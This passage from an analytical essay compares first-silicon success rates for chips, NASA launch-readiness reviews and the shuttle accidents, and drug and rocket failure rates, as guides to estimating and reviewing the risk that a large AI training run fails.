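| 7 nm | $8–10 million | More than $10 million |
| 3 nm | | About $40 million |

Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* (2025) also puts the cost of a 3 nm mask set at tens of millions of dollars.

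How much the cost of a mask set matters depends on how many chips share it. A $40 million set adds $4 to each chip if the company sells 10 million. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption*, the lithography specialist Harry Levinson gives the example of an upgrade for the American fleet of 19 B-2 bombers. At one chip per aircraft, the same masks would cost about $2 million per chip.

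The wait often costs more than the masks. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, written before factories adopted extreme ultraviolet light for printing, gives an average of 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer. At that rate, a 60-layer chip takes two to three months, plus time to make the masks, package the chips and test them. TechNode's *OpenAI's first AI chip to tape out at TSMC* (2025), which summarises a Reuters report, puts the whole process at about six months and tens of millions of dollars.

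A revision usually takes a few months, according to SemiAnalysis. Intel's Ice Lake server chip needed six revisions and went on sale 28 months after engineers first switched it on. Its successor, Sapphire Rapids, had been through 12 versions by mid-2022 and still wasn't ready. SemiAnalysis mostly blames poor verification and believes the delays hurt Intel far more than the cost of the masks did. Such delays could put a smaller company out of business.

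### How designers limit the cost of a mistake

Teams can make a cheap first version of a chip by putting several teams' designs on one test wafer, the disc of silicon from which a factory cuts chips. If 20 teams split a $10 million mask set equally, each pays $500,000, but gets only a few chips. OpenTitan made a preliminary version of its Earlgrey chip before the production tape-out.

OpenTitan also reused blocks that had worked. At a later milestone, the project required every block to pass at least the first verification stage, but blocks without major changes since the preliminary version had already passed a more advanced one. Reuse reduces the amount of new logic to test, but a proven block can still fail if the new design uses it differently.

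Designers can also prepare for repairs. A chip has transistors at the bottom and layers of metal wiring above them. Engineers scatter unused groups of transistors, called spare cells, around the layout. If they later find a bug, they may be able to fix it by wiring in the spare cells, which requires new masks for only a few metal layers. A factory can hold back wafers with finished transistors and add the corrected wiring later, which saves weeks. But a large fault may need more logic than the spare cells provide.

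Some faults can be handled without new hardware. Firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, can avoid the sequence of instructions that triggers a bug, or turn off the faulty feature. In 2014, Intel turned off TSX, a feature of its Haswell processors meant to help programs share memory, but the chips still worked without it.

According to *Performance Verification of the AmpereOne CPU Core* (2026), faults that slow a chip are especially hard to repair this way because they tend to lie deep in its design. A workaround may itself slow the chip and make it less competitive. All these measures increase the salvage value of a flawed chip, meaning what its maker can still use despite the fault.

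### Nvidia's Blackwell

Nvidia had to change the masks for Blackwell, its generation of AI chips announced in 2024. That August, *Nvidia's upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more* (Wong, 2024) relayed a report from The Information that a design flaw had caused the delay. Later that month, Nvidia acknowledged a mask change to improve yield, the share of manufactured chips that work (Fortune, 2024). The company expected to ship in the fourth quarter, at the late end of its original schedule.

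Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts that the new masks were complete and that "there were no functional changes necessary", according to Fierce Sensors. Huang later said the flaw was entirely Nvidia's fault, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Says Blackwell GPU Design Flaw Affecting Yields Is 100% Fixed*.

TechRadar's *100% Nvidia's fault* traces the problem to misaligned bridges in the package that holds each Blackwell processor. These tiny bridges join the processor's two pieces of silicon. If that account is right, even a perfect test of the logic would have missed the fault. Huang added that a Blackwell computer needed seven new types of chip, which all had to enter production at the same time.

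The Next Platform expected Nvidia's data-centre sales to exceed $100 billion a year, or about $2 billion a week (*Nvidia Says "Blackwell" GPU Issues Are Fixed, Ramp Starts In Fiscal Q4*). A delay of a few days could therefore postpone more revenue than a mask set costs, although customers could still buy Nvidia's previous chips.

### How many chips work first time?

Siemens, which sells chip-design software, and Wilson Research Group have surveyed engineers about their projects since 2007. Siemens' *Part 12*, a report on the 2022 results, puts the long-run rate of first-silicon success at about 30%.

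| Survey | First-silicon success | How Siemens found respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 32% | Industry lists |
| 2022 | 24% | Industry lists |
| 2024 | 14.4% | A company that supplies survey participants |
| 2026 | 5% | A company that supplies survey participants |

The last column matters because the two groups may work on different kinds of project. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* says the new survey method seems to have reached more people responsible for whole systems, who may also see more failures, and advises caution in comparing results from before and after the change. The fall from 24% to 14.4% could therefore be partly due to a change in who answered.

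Siemens' own accounts of the change also conflict. Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) describes a random sample from several industry lists, which sounds like the old method. It also says Siemens left out its account teams' customer list to avoid bias.

The fall from 14.4% to 5% is a fairer comparison. The 2026 survey had 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on fixed-circuit chips ("IC/ASIC" in the survey) and the rest on FPGAs. Five per cent of 320 is 16 people, so the true rate among similar engineers could plausibly be from 3% to 8%, which is still well below 14.4%. Sampling error would rarely produce such a gap, even if only 150 people had answered the question in 2024. But respondents described their own projects, several may have worked on the same one, and some of the 2024 questions had many missing answers.

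Siemens also has a commercial interest in the result, and its 2025 article on first-silicon success ends by promoting its verification software. The figures may still be right, but no independent count of respins is available to check them.

A chip that misses on this measure can still succeed as a product. The survey records how many versions a project needed before production, and most chips that need a respin do reach production. Blackwell would presumably count as a miss, although it needed no functional changes. The survey may also leave out some worse outcomes, since a cancelled project never reaches production. For both reasons, the 5% is a poor estimate of how often chip projects fail altogether.

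In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Frank Schirrmeister of the design-software company Synopsys says that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins, or revised versions of a chip. This can be sensible if time is short, because a manufactured chip runs tests far faster than a simulator.

Suppose a design has a 20% chance of working first time, and three more months of verification would raise that to 50%. If a respin takes four months and always solves the problem, taping out now means an average delay of 0.8 × 4, or 3.2 months. Waiting means an average delay of 3 + 0.5 × 4, or 5 months. On average, the company gets its product sooner by taping out the weaker design, although it pays for more respins. A fall in first-silicon success could therefore reflect a deliberate choice as well as worse engineering.

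Other changes may have lowered the rate. Siemens points to carmakers and cloud companies that have started designing chips without decades of experience. Matt Graham of Cadence, another design-software company, told Semiconductor Engineering that some firms had gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year without hiring enough people to match.

### When every part passes its own tests

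Siemens interprets the 2026 results differently. In Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study*, it argues that the main risk is moving from faults inside individual blocks to faults in how the parts work together. A product can fail when its hardware, firmware and a real workload first run together, even if each block is correct, coverage is complete, proofs pass and software starts in emulation.

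A processor's firmware might, for example, slow the memory to save power. The memory team tests the memory at the slower speed, the processor team tests the processor with fast memory, and both tests pass. But if the processor's design relies on data always arriving within 100 cycles, and the slowed memory sometimes takes 120, the product will occasionally fail. Neither team has made an obvious mistake, because neither was responsible for checking the timing assumption.

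SignOff Semiconductors describes a similar fault in factory testing. Test equipment can make far more of a chip's circuits switch at once than normal use does. The extra current lowers the voltage, and good chips fail the test. Checks limited to normal operation would miss the problem because the circuits and their power supply work in normal use.

The survey gives some support to Siemens' interpretation, since respondents reported that firmware, security, safety and power contributed to respins. But ordinary logic errors remain a major cause, and chips have contained interacting parts for decades. The results are consistent with a growing problem at the boundaries between parts, but they don't show how much of the fall in the success rate, if any, it explains.

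### Combining changes in one training run

An AI lab takes a similar risk when it tests many changes separately and then combines them in one large training run. A new optimiser, data mixture and number format might each improve a small model but conflict when used together. For example, pretraining with the Muon optimiser sometimes conflicted with later fine-tuning.

The number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of changes. A run with n changes has n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs. If each pair has an independent probability p of a harmful interaction, the chance of at least one is

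1 − (1 − p)^(n(n − 1) ÷ 2).

The table compares this with the risk from faults in the individual changes. The probabilities are hypothetical.

| Changes | Pairs | Chance of a fault in at least one change, at 1% each | Chance of at least one bad pair, at 0.1% each | Chance of at least one bad pair, at 1% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 45 | 10% | 4% | 36% |
| 20 | 190 | 18% | 17% | 85% |
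| 30 | 435 | 26% | 35% | 99% |

With 20 changes, a 1-in-1,000 risk from each pair adds about as much total risk as a 1-in-100 risk from each change. Doubling the changes from 10 to 20 roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so a lab that saves improvements for one big run takes on much more risk from interactions between changes than one that introduces them gradually.

The real risk is unlikely to be the same for every pair of changes. A change to the data may barely interact with a change to the number format, while two changes to the same part of the network may conflict often. The formula also leaves out faults that need three or more changes to occur. Some conflicts may only cancel part of the expected gain rather than ruin the run.

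Testing all the changes together in a small run reduces the risk. If the test exposes 80% of conflicting pairs and the lab fixes them, a 1% risk per pair falls to 0.2%, and the chance of at least one conflicting pair among 20 changes falls from 85% to 32%. The reduction would be smaller if many of the conflicts appeared only in large runs.

If the combined test fails, the lab still has to find the cause, and it can do so by removing one change at a time. If a single pair among 20 changes causes the fault, the fault disappears whenever either change is missing, so 20 small runs can identify the pair without testing all 190 pairs. Engineers often split the changes into two halves and test each half instead, but this works less well because the two bad changes land in different halves 53% of the time, and then both halves pass.

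## How is a space mission cleared to launch, and what do the reviews miss?

NASA, the US space agency, cannot call back a crewed rocket after launch, whereas a chipmaker can pay for new masks if its first silicon fails. NASA therefore puts a mission through two sets of reviews. Over several years, the project must pass a series of gates to receive funding. In the last few weeks before launch, NASA holds separate reviews to decide whether the finished rocket is ready to fly. In past launch reviews, NASA cleared the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia for the flights on which they were destroyed, although it already had evidence of the fault in both cases.

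### Gates that release money

NASA calls the gates in the first layer key decision points. It introduced them after criticism from the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor. According to *7120.5D*, a summary of the rules by NASA's Goddard centre, their purpose is to "force a conscious decision" on whether a project is ready for its next phase.

Under a NASA (2024) directive that was due to expire in December 2025, a project passes up to six decision points, labelled A to F. The first two cover the concept and the requirements. At C, NASA accepts the preliminary design and commits to a cost and a date. For projects of $250 million or more, it also makes this commitment to Congress. D allows assembly and testing, E covers launch and operations, and F covers closing the mission down.

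One named official makes each decision. For the largest projects this is NASA's associate administrator, and for others it is usually the head of the mission directorate, the division responsible for the project. Before the decision, a standing review board independent of the project assesses its design, budget, schedule and risks. The official then signs a memorandum that records the decision and how far the project manager may depart from the plan without new approval.

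Projects expected to cost more than $250 million also need a joint cost and schedule confidence level at point C. This is the probability that the remaining development will finish both within budget and on time. NASA normally budgets for 70%, and anyone who approves less must justify it in writing.

The joint figure is a stricter test than separate figures for budget and schedule. If a project has an 80% chance of meeting its budget and an 80% chance of meeting its date, the chance of meeting both is 64% if the two are independent. It could reach 80% only if the project always missed both together. Even at a joint figure of 70%, three projects in ten should miss their budget, their date or both if the forecasts are accurate. The figure also doesn't measure whether the rocket will work.

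### The last weeks before launch

The main gate in the second layer is the flight readiness review, where managers decide whether the mission may proceed towards launch. They consider the rocket, the ground equipment, the staff and the procedures. A separate safety review comes first, so that the heads of engineering, safety and medicine can decide whether they agree with going ahead.

On launch day, the launch director polls the teams again. The rocket and the weather must also meet launch criteria, which are limits NASA sets in advance. These work like temporary kill criteria, because exceeding one stops the countdown but doesn't end the project.

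| Gate | Who decides | Evidence | How to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key decision point | Associate administrator or head of the mission directorate | Independent board's assessment, cost and schedule forecasts | Formal dissent |
| Flight readiness review | Senior managers, with the head of the mission directorate approving launch readiness | Test results, unfinished work, remaining risks | "No go" in the poll, or formal dissent |
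| Launch-day poll | Launch director and senior mission managers | Current state of the rocket, crew, ground equipment and weather | "No go", or a request to hold the countdown |
| Launch criteria | Managers and engineers, before the countdown | Sensor and weather readings | Not needed if a reading exceeds its limit |

NASA's rules give someone who doubts a decision three choices: agree, disagree but fully support it, or raise a formal dissent. A formal dissent goes to managers at least two levels above the original decision. If there is time, the two sides write down the facts they agree on and their reasons for disagreeing. The dissenter can appeal all the way to NASA's Administrator.

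The engineering, safety and medical specialists who check a project get their funding from outside it, which gives them some of the independence that Lilly's Chorus unit had. They must formally agree to any remaining safety risk, and the people who will take that risk must consent to it. However, if a specialist disputes a decision, the project manager can proceed while more senior officials settle it.

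### Artemis II and its two rehearsals

Artemis II, which took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, shows how the last few weeks before a launch work. Its rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS), had flown only once before, on the uncrewed Artemis I mission in 2022.

On 2 February 2026, the launch team fuelled the rocket and practised the countdown. Hydrogen leaked from the connection between the fuel line and the rocket. According to NASA (2026), engineers paused the flow so the seals could warm up and settle, and then filled the tanks. But the leak suddenly grew late in the countdown, and a computer stopped the clock with about five minutes left. NASA gave up its February launch dates.

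The leak had exceeded a limit of 16% hydrogen in the space around the connection. The limit had been 4% during Artemis I, when similar leaks delayed the launch for months (Clark, 2026, *NASA has a new problem to fix before the next Artemis II*). John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said engineers had put hydrogen into the space and could not ignite it at 16%.

Relaxing a limit that a rocket has trouble meeting should raise suspicion. In NASA's favour, it made the change between missions, based it on a test, and kept to the new limit even when that meant missing a launch date. But Clark points out that NASA had spent three years getting comfortable with a larger leak instead of fixing it.

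NASA and Boeing never built a full-size test model of the rocket's main stage, which made the leak hard to fix in advance. Honeycutt said that "we're pretty limited as to how much realism we can put into the test" (Dinner, 2026, *NASA had 3 years to fix fuel leaks on its Artemis moon rocket*). Amit Kshatriya, NASA's associate administrator, thought that vibration during the rocket's slow journey to the pad might have contributed to the leak.

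Technicians replaced two seals. A partial fuelling on 12 February ended early, apparently because of a frozen filter (Spaceflight Now, 2026, *Moon mission fueling test concludes with no major problems*). The second full rehearsal, on 19 February, went well. Hydrogen peaked at 1.6% (Clark, 2026, *After fueling test, optimism grows for March launch of Artemis II*), so the rocket would have passed even under the old limit. The next day, NASA announced that it was aiming for a 6 March launch.

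That night, engineers could not get helium to flow through the upper stage, which needs it to pressurise the fuel tanks. NASA (2026) noted that the system had worked in both rehearsals and failed only during routine operations afterwards. *Artemis II Delayed Due to Upper Stage Problem* (2026) quotes NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman as saying that a similar failure had occurred on Artemis I and that NASA had taken steps to prevent another. Engineers could reach the fault only indoors, so NASA moved the rocket back to its assembly building on 25 February and lost the March launch dates too.

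The Artemis II flight readiness review took place on 12 March. KWBU's *Artemis II leaders unanimously vote to move forward with mission in April* (2026) reports that Kshatriya asked for any dissent and attendees sat quietly to give people time to speak, but nobody objected. The astronauts took part from Houston. Every team polled "go", although NASA's *Artemis II Flight Readiness Polls Go to Proceed Toward April Launch* (2026) reports that the launch was conditional on finishing the remaining work. Managers decided against a third rehearsal, so the next full fuelling would be for the launch itself.

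Honeycutt was reluctant to estimate the risk from so little data. He said the chance of the mission not going exactly as planned was probably higher than 1 in 50, but much lower than the 1 in 2 he associated with new rockets.

Artemis II launched on 1 April and splashed down on 10 April. NASA (2026) reported that the rocket put the Orion capsule precisely where it needed to be and that the heat shield performed as expected. The flight still revealed faults, including a helium leak in Orion. Ars Technica's *Orion helium leak no threat to Artemis II reentry* (2026) reported that the leak would require a redesign.

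### The decision to keep the heat shield

NASA made its most disputed decision about Artemis II more than a year before the launch. On Artemis I, pieces of charred material had broken off Orion's heat shield during re-entry. NASA traced this to gas that built up inside the shield and cracked it.

Ground tests before Artemis I had missed the problem because they heated the material much faster than the real re-entry did. The faster heating produced a porous char that let the gas escape. In flight, gentler heating produced gas without enough porous char to release it. A harsher test can therefore miss a failure that occurs under milder conditions, because it can trigger a different physical process.

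After 121 more tests, NASA's teams unanimously agreed that they could make a case for flying Artemis II with its existing heat shield on a different re-entry path. An independent panel had agreed with them about the cause. But National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* reported that this shield was even less permeable to gas than the first, and that replacing it would have caused a long delay.

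Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield engineer, objected to carrying a crew before an uncrewed flight had tested the new path, according to Scientific American. Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, served on the independent panel. He called the heat shield "deviant" in an interview quoted by KEYT, but believed NASA understood the problem.

In January 2026, Isaacman invited Camarda to a meeting about the heat shield. Camarda writes in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* that Isaacman opened the meeting by saying the decision was final. A meeting held on those terms cannot serve as a gate, though it can explain the decision to its critics.

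The crew's safe return does little to settle the argument. Suppose someone had thought the shield was equally likely to have a 1% or a 10% chance of failing. One safe flight would raise their confidence in the lower figure only from 50% to 52%, because a shield with a 10% risk would also usually survive. The shield's condition is better evidence. It lost much less char than the Artemis I shield, and its behaviour matched the ground tests NASA had run since that flight.

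### Challenger

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint, but they had stiffened in the cold.

The evening before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast was for temperatures around freezing. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers after a private discussion. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the officials who made the final launch decision never heard about the objection.

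The discussion suffered from a simple error in how people looked at the data. O-rings had shown heat damage on seven earlier flights, at temperatures from 53 to 75°F, which suggested no clear pattern. But the commission found a strong pattern when it included the flights without damage:

| O-ring temperature | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F (17°C) or lower | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F (19°C) or higher | 20 | 3 |

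If temperature had made no difference, there was about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley later estimated, in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F (−1°C), and that waiting for 60°F (16°C) would have cut it to about 2%. They had hindsight but used data that existed before the launch.

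In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how experienced people had accepted damaged O-rings for so long, a process she called the "normalization of deviance". The design did not allow for any damage, but engineers found some after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed it and concluded that the joint had enough margin, and the shuttle flew again. Each safe return made the next case of damage seem more normal. Vaughan argued that managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, so stricter obedience to them would not have prevented the accident.

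The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, criticised NASA's reasoning about safety margins. When an O-ring eroded a third of the way through, managers took this to mean it had a safety factor of three. Feynman argued that the O-rings were not meant to erode at all, so any erosion showed that the engineers did not understand the joint.

An organisation must be able to relax a limit that turns out to be too strict. The new hydrogen limit for Artemis II was at least based on a test that could have shown it to be dangerous. Previous safe flights are weaker evidence that a relaxed limit is safe, especially if conditions will be different on the next flight, as they were on Challenger's last.

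### Columbia

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth 16 days later, killing its crew of seven. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, although the design requirements did not permit it. Three months before, a large piece had come off the same part of the tank and dented a booster. At the next flight readiness review, managers accepted an argument that it was safe to keep flying.

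While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests. Analysts instead estimated the damage with a model called Crater. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the piece of foam that hit the wing was about 400 times larger than the debris used to calibrate the model. Scaling laws are unreliable for the same reason when they are extrapolated far beyond the runs used to fit them. After the accident, investigators fired foam at a section of wing and made a hole about 40 centimetres across.

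In both shuttle accidents, managers in effect asked engineers to prove that the flight was unsafe. The Columbia engineers needed pictures to prove this, but managers saw little reason to get them without proof. The board thought another shuttle might have been able to rescue the crew if NASA had discovered the damage early, though the rescue would have been difficult and risky.

### Starliner

Boeing's Starliner capsule flew its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, in June 2024. Engineers had found a small helium leak before launch and judged it acceptable. More leaks appeared in space, and five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the International Space Station. NASA sent Starliner home empty. The astronauts, who had expected to stay about eight days, returned in a SpaceX capsule after nine months.

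There had already been warnings on both uncrewed test flights. In 2019, a software error prevented Starliner from reaching the station, and in 2022 it reached the station despite thruster failures. In February 2026, NASA published an investigation of the crewed flight and classified it as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, although nobody was hurt. The investigators blamed a combination of hardware faults, gaps in testing, and poor leadership and culture. They also found that inquiries into earlier faults had often stopped before finding the underlying cause.

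Starliner landed safely without its crew, but that does not show that NASA was wrong to keep them off it, because a capsule with a 10% chance of killing its crew would still land safely nine times out of ten.

### Is a unanimous poll evidence of safety?

The value of a unanimous "go" depends on how likely the same result would be if the rocket had a fatal flaw. Suppose there is a 10% chance of such a flaw, ten teams vote, and no team objects to a sound rocket. The table shows how much risk would remain after a unanimous "go":

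| How the teams judge the rocket | Chance of a unanimous "go" despite a flaw | Remaining chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Each has an independent 30% chance of finding the flaw and objecting | 3% | 0.3% |
| As above, but half of those who find it stay silent | 20% | 2% |
| All rely on one analysis with a 30% chance of finding the flaw | 70% | 7% |

Ten teams that rely on the same analysis provide little more evidence than one. This was partly true of the heat-shield decision, because most people at the readiness review had to rely on the specialists who had investigated the shield.

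NASA's second option for doubters, to disagree but fully support the decision, further weakens the poll as evidence of confidence, because someone who takes it may still vote "go". Kshatriya's silent pause gave people a better chance to speak, but they still had to do so in front of colleagues who wanted to launch. NASA would have learned more by privately collecting each team's risk estimate beforehand.

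NASA has also launched without unanimous support. Before a shuttle flight in July 2006, NASA's chief engineer and head of safety voted "no go" because of the danger from foam. They did not appeal when Administrator Michael Griffin decided to launch, partly because the crew could have sheltered on the space station if foam had damaged the shuttle. The flight ended safely. Their votes at least left a record of the disagreement and of the reason for accepting the risk.

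Much of a readiness review's value comes from the preparation, because teams have to find and settle problems before the poll. The National Space Society's *Artemis II Passes Flight Readiness Review* describes the discussions as intense and open. A unanimous poll is expected if the preparation is thorough, but it can also happen when the preparation is poor.

### Starship's cheaper failures

SpaceX develops Starship, a very large reusable rocket, by launching early versions without a crew, accepting that it may lose them, and then changing the next version. Between April 2023 and October 2025 it made 11 test flights. The upper stage reached a controlled splashdown on five and was lost on the other six. SpaceX also caught the returning booster at the launch tower three times, which reviews on the ground could not have shown to be possible.

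After three successful splashdowns in 2024, SpaceX introduced a new version of the upper stage and lost it on each of the next three flights. Another exploded on a test stand in June 2025. The next two flights succeeded. After some of the failures, debris fell near Caribbean islands and airliners had to change course.

The same approach would be expensive for SLS. Clark cites an estimate from NASA's inspector general that each rocket costs more than $2 billion, and more than three years passed between the first two flights. Honeycutt acknowledged that long gaps add risk because teams get out of practice. Long gaps also encourage managers to put more new things into each flight. The Space Review reports that NASA's safety advisers had worried about how many things Artemis III would try for the first time. NASA has since turned that mission into a test in Earth orbit and moved the Moon landing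 to a later flight. Putting fewer new elements into each flight reduces the number of untested combinations, just as making fewer changes does in a training run.

The choice between the two approaches depends more on what is at stake than on who builds the rocket. SpaceX also carries astronauts in its Dragon capsule, and those flights go through NASA's readiness reviews.

### When more review is worth its cost

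Let c be the cost of further review, including the delay, and L the cost of a failure. If the review would reduce the probability of failure from p₀ to p₁, it is worth doing when

c < (p₀ − p₁) × L.

The following figures are hypothetical. The loss for the crewed flight includes the astronauts' lives, the spacecraft and years of interrupted missions.

| | Crewed flight | Uncrewed test |
|---|---|---|
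| Cost of a failure | $20 billion | $200 million |
| Cost of another month of review | $100 million | $50 million |
| Reduction in failure probability needed | 0.5 percentage points | 25 percentage points |

If another month reduces the crewed flight's risk from 3% to 2%, it saves $200 million on average, twice what the month costs. Reducing the uncrewed test's risk from 50% to 40% is a larger improvement but saves only $20 million, less than the month costs, so the company should launch the test without waiting. A failed test may also reveal a fault that review would have missed. That knowledge adds to the test's salvage value and so lowers the net cost of failure.

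Challenger's launch fails this test. By Dalal and colleagues' estimates, waiting for warmer weather would have cut the risk by about 11 percentage points. The replacement shuttle cost about $1.7 billion, so waiting was worth almost $190 million, far more than a few days' delay would have cost. That figure leaves out the seven lives lost and the 32 months before shuttles flew again.

The formula also shows why another meeting may be worth little even when the stakes are enormous. If the same people look at the same charts again, the probability of failure hardly changes. By contrast, plotting all the shuttle flights instead of only the damaged ones could have changed the decision, and would have taken minutes. Photographs of Columbia's wing could also have changed the decision, and would have cost little compared with a shuttle.

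A training run is usually closer to the uncrewed test, although some writers compare superintelligence to a space probe that nobody can repair after launch. Suppose a failed run would waste $300 million and another week of checks would cost $30 million in delay. The checks are worthwhile if they reduce the chance of failure by more than 10 percentage points. If the lab could recover two-thirds of the run's value from checkpoints, a failure would waste only $100 million, and the checks would have to reduce the chance of failure by more than 30 percentage points.

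## Can these failure rates serve as forecasts for training runs?

To decide whether another week of checks is worthwhile, a lab needs to estimate how likely the training run is to fail. The other three fields already have failure rates, but each measures something different. The rocket figure comes from *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure* (2025), an article by Seradata, which maintains a database of launches.

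| Headline rate | What counts as failure | Starting point | What usually follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% of drug programmes, 2011–2020 | The drug never wins approval for that disease | Entry into Phase I | The programme ends |
| 95% of fixed-circuit chip projects, 2026 survey | The chip needs more than one manufactured version | First manufacture | A corrected chip goes into production |
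| 45% of new rockets since 2010 | The first flight fails | First launch | The maker tries again or gives up |

Applying one field's definition of failure to another changes the failure rate. A drug fails only if it never wins approval. If rockets were also counted as failures only when they never reached orbit, their failure rate would be at most 20% instead of 45%, because at least 10 of the 18 rockets that failed on their first flight had reached orbit by March 2025.

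A failure rate also depends on the stage from which it is counted. *Small Launchers 2025* (Kulu, 2025) tracked 216 small rockets, while Seradata's list has only 40 new rockets of any size that had flown since 2010. Most of Kulu's 216 have probably never flown, so a failure rate counted from the design stage would be much higher than one that covers only rockets that have flown. The 92% failure rate for drugs is counted from Phase I. A frontier training run starts only after many small experiments, so the Phase III failure rate of about 42% is arguably a closer match.

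### One industry, several success rates

BIO calculated its 7.9% likelihood of approval by multiplying the success rates of the phases. Schuhmacher and colleagues instead compared drugs tested with drugs approved, and found 274 approvals from 2,092 active ingredients in 2006–2022, or 13.1%. Their headline figure of 14.3% is the average of the 18 companies' individual rates, so Eisai, with 38 ingredients, counts as much as Pfizer, with 234.

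Much of the difference from BIO's figure arises because BIO counts each disease a drug is tested for separately, while Schuhmacher and colleagues count each drug once. A drug approved for one of three diseases is therefore one success in three for BIO, but one in one for Schuhmacher and colleagues. Their sample also includes only large companies. Multiplying phase rates is also less reliable because some trials now combine two phases or skip one.

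The newer method has its own flaws. A drug that entered trials in 2020 counts against its company, although it probably had too little time to win approval before the study ended in 2022. Some approvals early in the period were also for drugs that had entered trials before it began. Schuhmacher and colleagues acknowledge they could not correct for either problem.

Published estimates of the drug success rate range from under 7% to over 25%. The high end comes from cancer drugs at the 20 largest companies in 1990–2005, while a study of 14 large companies in 2018–2022 found 10.8%. A lab that wanted to use a drug success rate to forecast its training runs could find a published source for almost any figure in that range.

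### How often do new rockets fail?

After the Artemis II readiness review, John Honeycutt said that about one new rocket in two succeeds. Seradata's data support this, at least for first flights. Since 2010, 22 of 40 first flights have succeeded, or 55%, though with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be from 40 to 69%.

But Artemis II was its rocket's second flight. Scientific American's *NASA says teams are ‘go’ for fresh Artemis II moon launch attempt* put the chance of the mission going exactly to plan at just above a coin toss, although Honeycutt had added that "we're in a much better position than that". Failure rates fall quickly after the first flight:

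| Flight of a new rocket | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18 of 40 | 45% |
| Second | 7 of 26 | 27% |
| Third | 1 of 18 | 6% |
| Fourth | 2 of 13 | 15% |
| Fifth | 0 of 12 | 0% |

The Artemis rocket had also succeeded on its first flight. Of the 13 other rockets in the list that did so and then flew again, only two failed on their second flight.

Part of the decline comes from engineers fixing faults, and part from companies abandoning unreliable rockets. ABL's RS-1, for example, failed on its first flight, and the company later left the launch business. Seradata's combined failure rate for the first five flights, 11.7%, includes only the 12 rockets that reached a fifth flight.

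The choice of period can also change the rate. An older Seradata article, *Analysis and Data*, gives a first-flight failure rate of 50% since 1990 and 30% since 2000, but the second figure is based on only ten flights. The Space Review argues that the earliest launches of the space age are a poor guide to modern rockets because engineers have learned a lot since then. The failure rate across all orbital launches is much lower. Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics* lists 403 failures in 7,390 attempts, or 5.5%, but most of those attempts were not first flights.

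Failure rates depend heavily on the developer's experience. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) covers American developers with at least five previous successful launches. On the first two flights of their new models, 15 of 151 launches failed, about 1 in 10. The new models include existing rockets with a significant change, such as a new engine, so many of them were largely proven.

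Cross and Vesely then adjusted the rate for a particular design, a hypothetical two-stage rocket. They combined the historical failure rates of engines, stage separation and other elements, and got a 13.4% chance of failure on the first flight. Giving credit for parts that had already flown on other rockets reduced it to 9%.

The first Artemis rocket was a new design, which suggests a risk near 45%. But experienced organisations built it with reused shuttle technology, which suggests a risk closer to 10%. Both descriptions are accurate, and the launch data alone can't establish which one to base the forecast on.

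Even the result of a launch can be disputed. Blue Origin's New Glenn reached orbit on its first flight in January 2025, so Seradata counts the launch as a success, but *12 times rockets and spacecraft crashed and burned in 2025* (2025) lists its lost booster among the year's failed landings. Isar Aerospace's chief executive called the flight of its Spectrum rocket "a great success", although the rocket fell into the sea after about 30 seconds.

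### What would count as a failed training run?

A crash is the easiest failure to recognise, but usually the least important. Hardware faults are frequent on large clusters, and engineers resume from a checkpoint, so counting every restart as a failure would mean that almost any long run failed. *K2-Horizon* (2026), an unusually open report on a family of language models, gives the length of every pretraining run and the number of loss spikes and rollbacks, including for a model with 375 billion parameters. It defines a restart as resuming from the latest checkpoint, which loses at most 250 steps, and a rollback as returning to an earlier one.

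Counting rollbacks makes more sense, but then it is unclear what counts as one run. *K2-V2* (2025) describes how its team reconstructed a "clean run" by joining the checkpoints that led to the final model, and analysed the abandoned stretches separately. If a team abandons four such stretches before finishing a model, an outsider who counts finished models would record one success in one attempt, while an engineer who counts stretches would record one in five.

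A third definition of failure is a final loss worse than forecast. Applying it requires a written forecast and a tolerance. Marin's forecast for its largest run was accurate to within 0.2%, so it would pass with a tolerance of 1% and fail with one of 0.1%.

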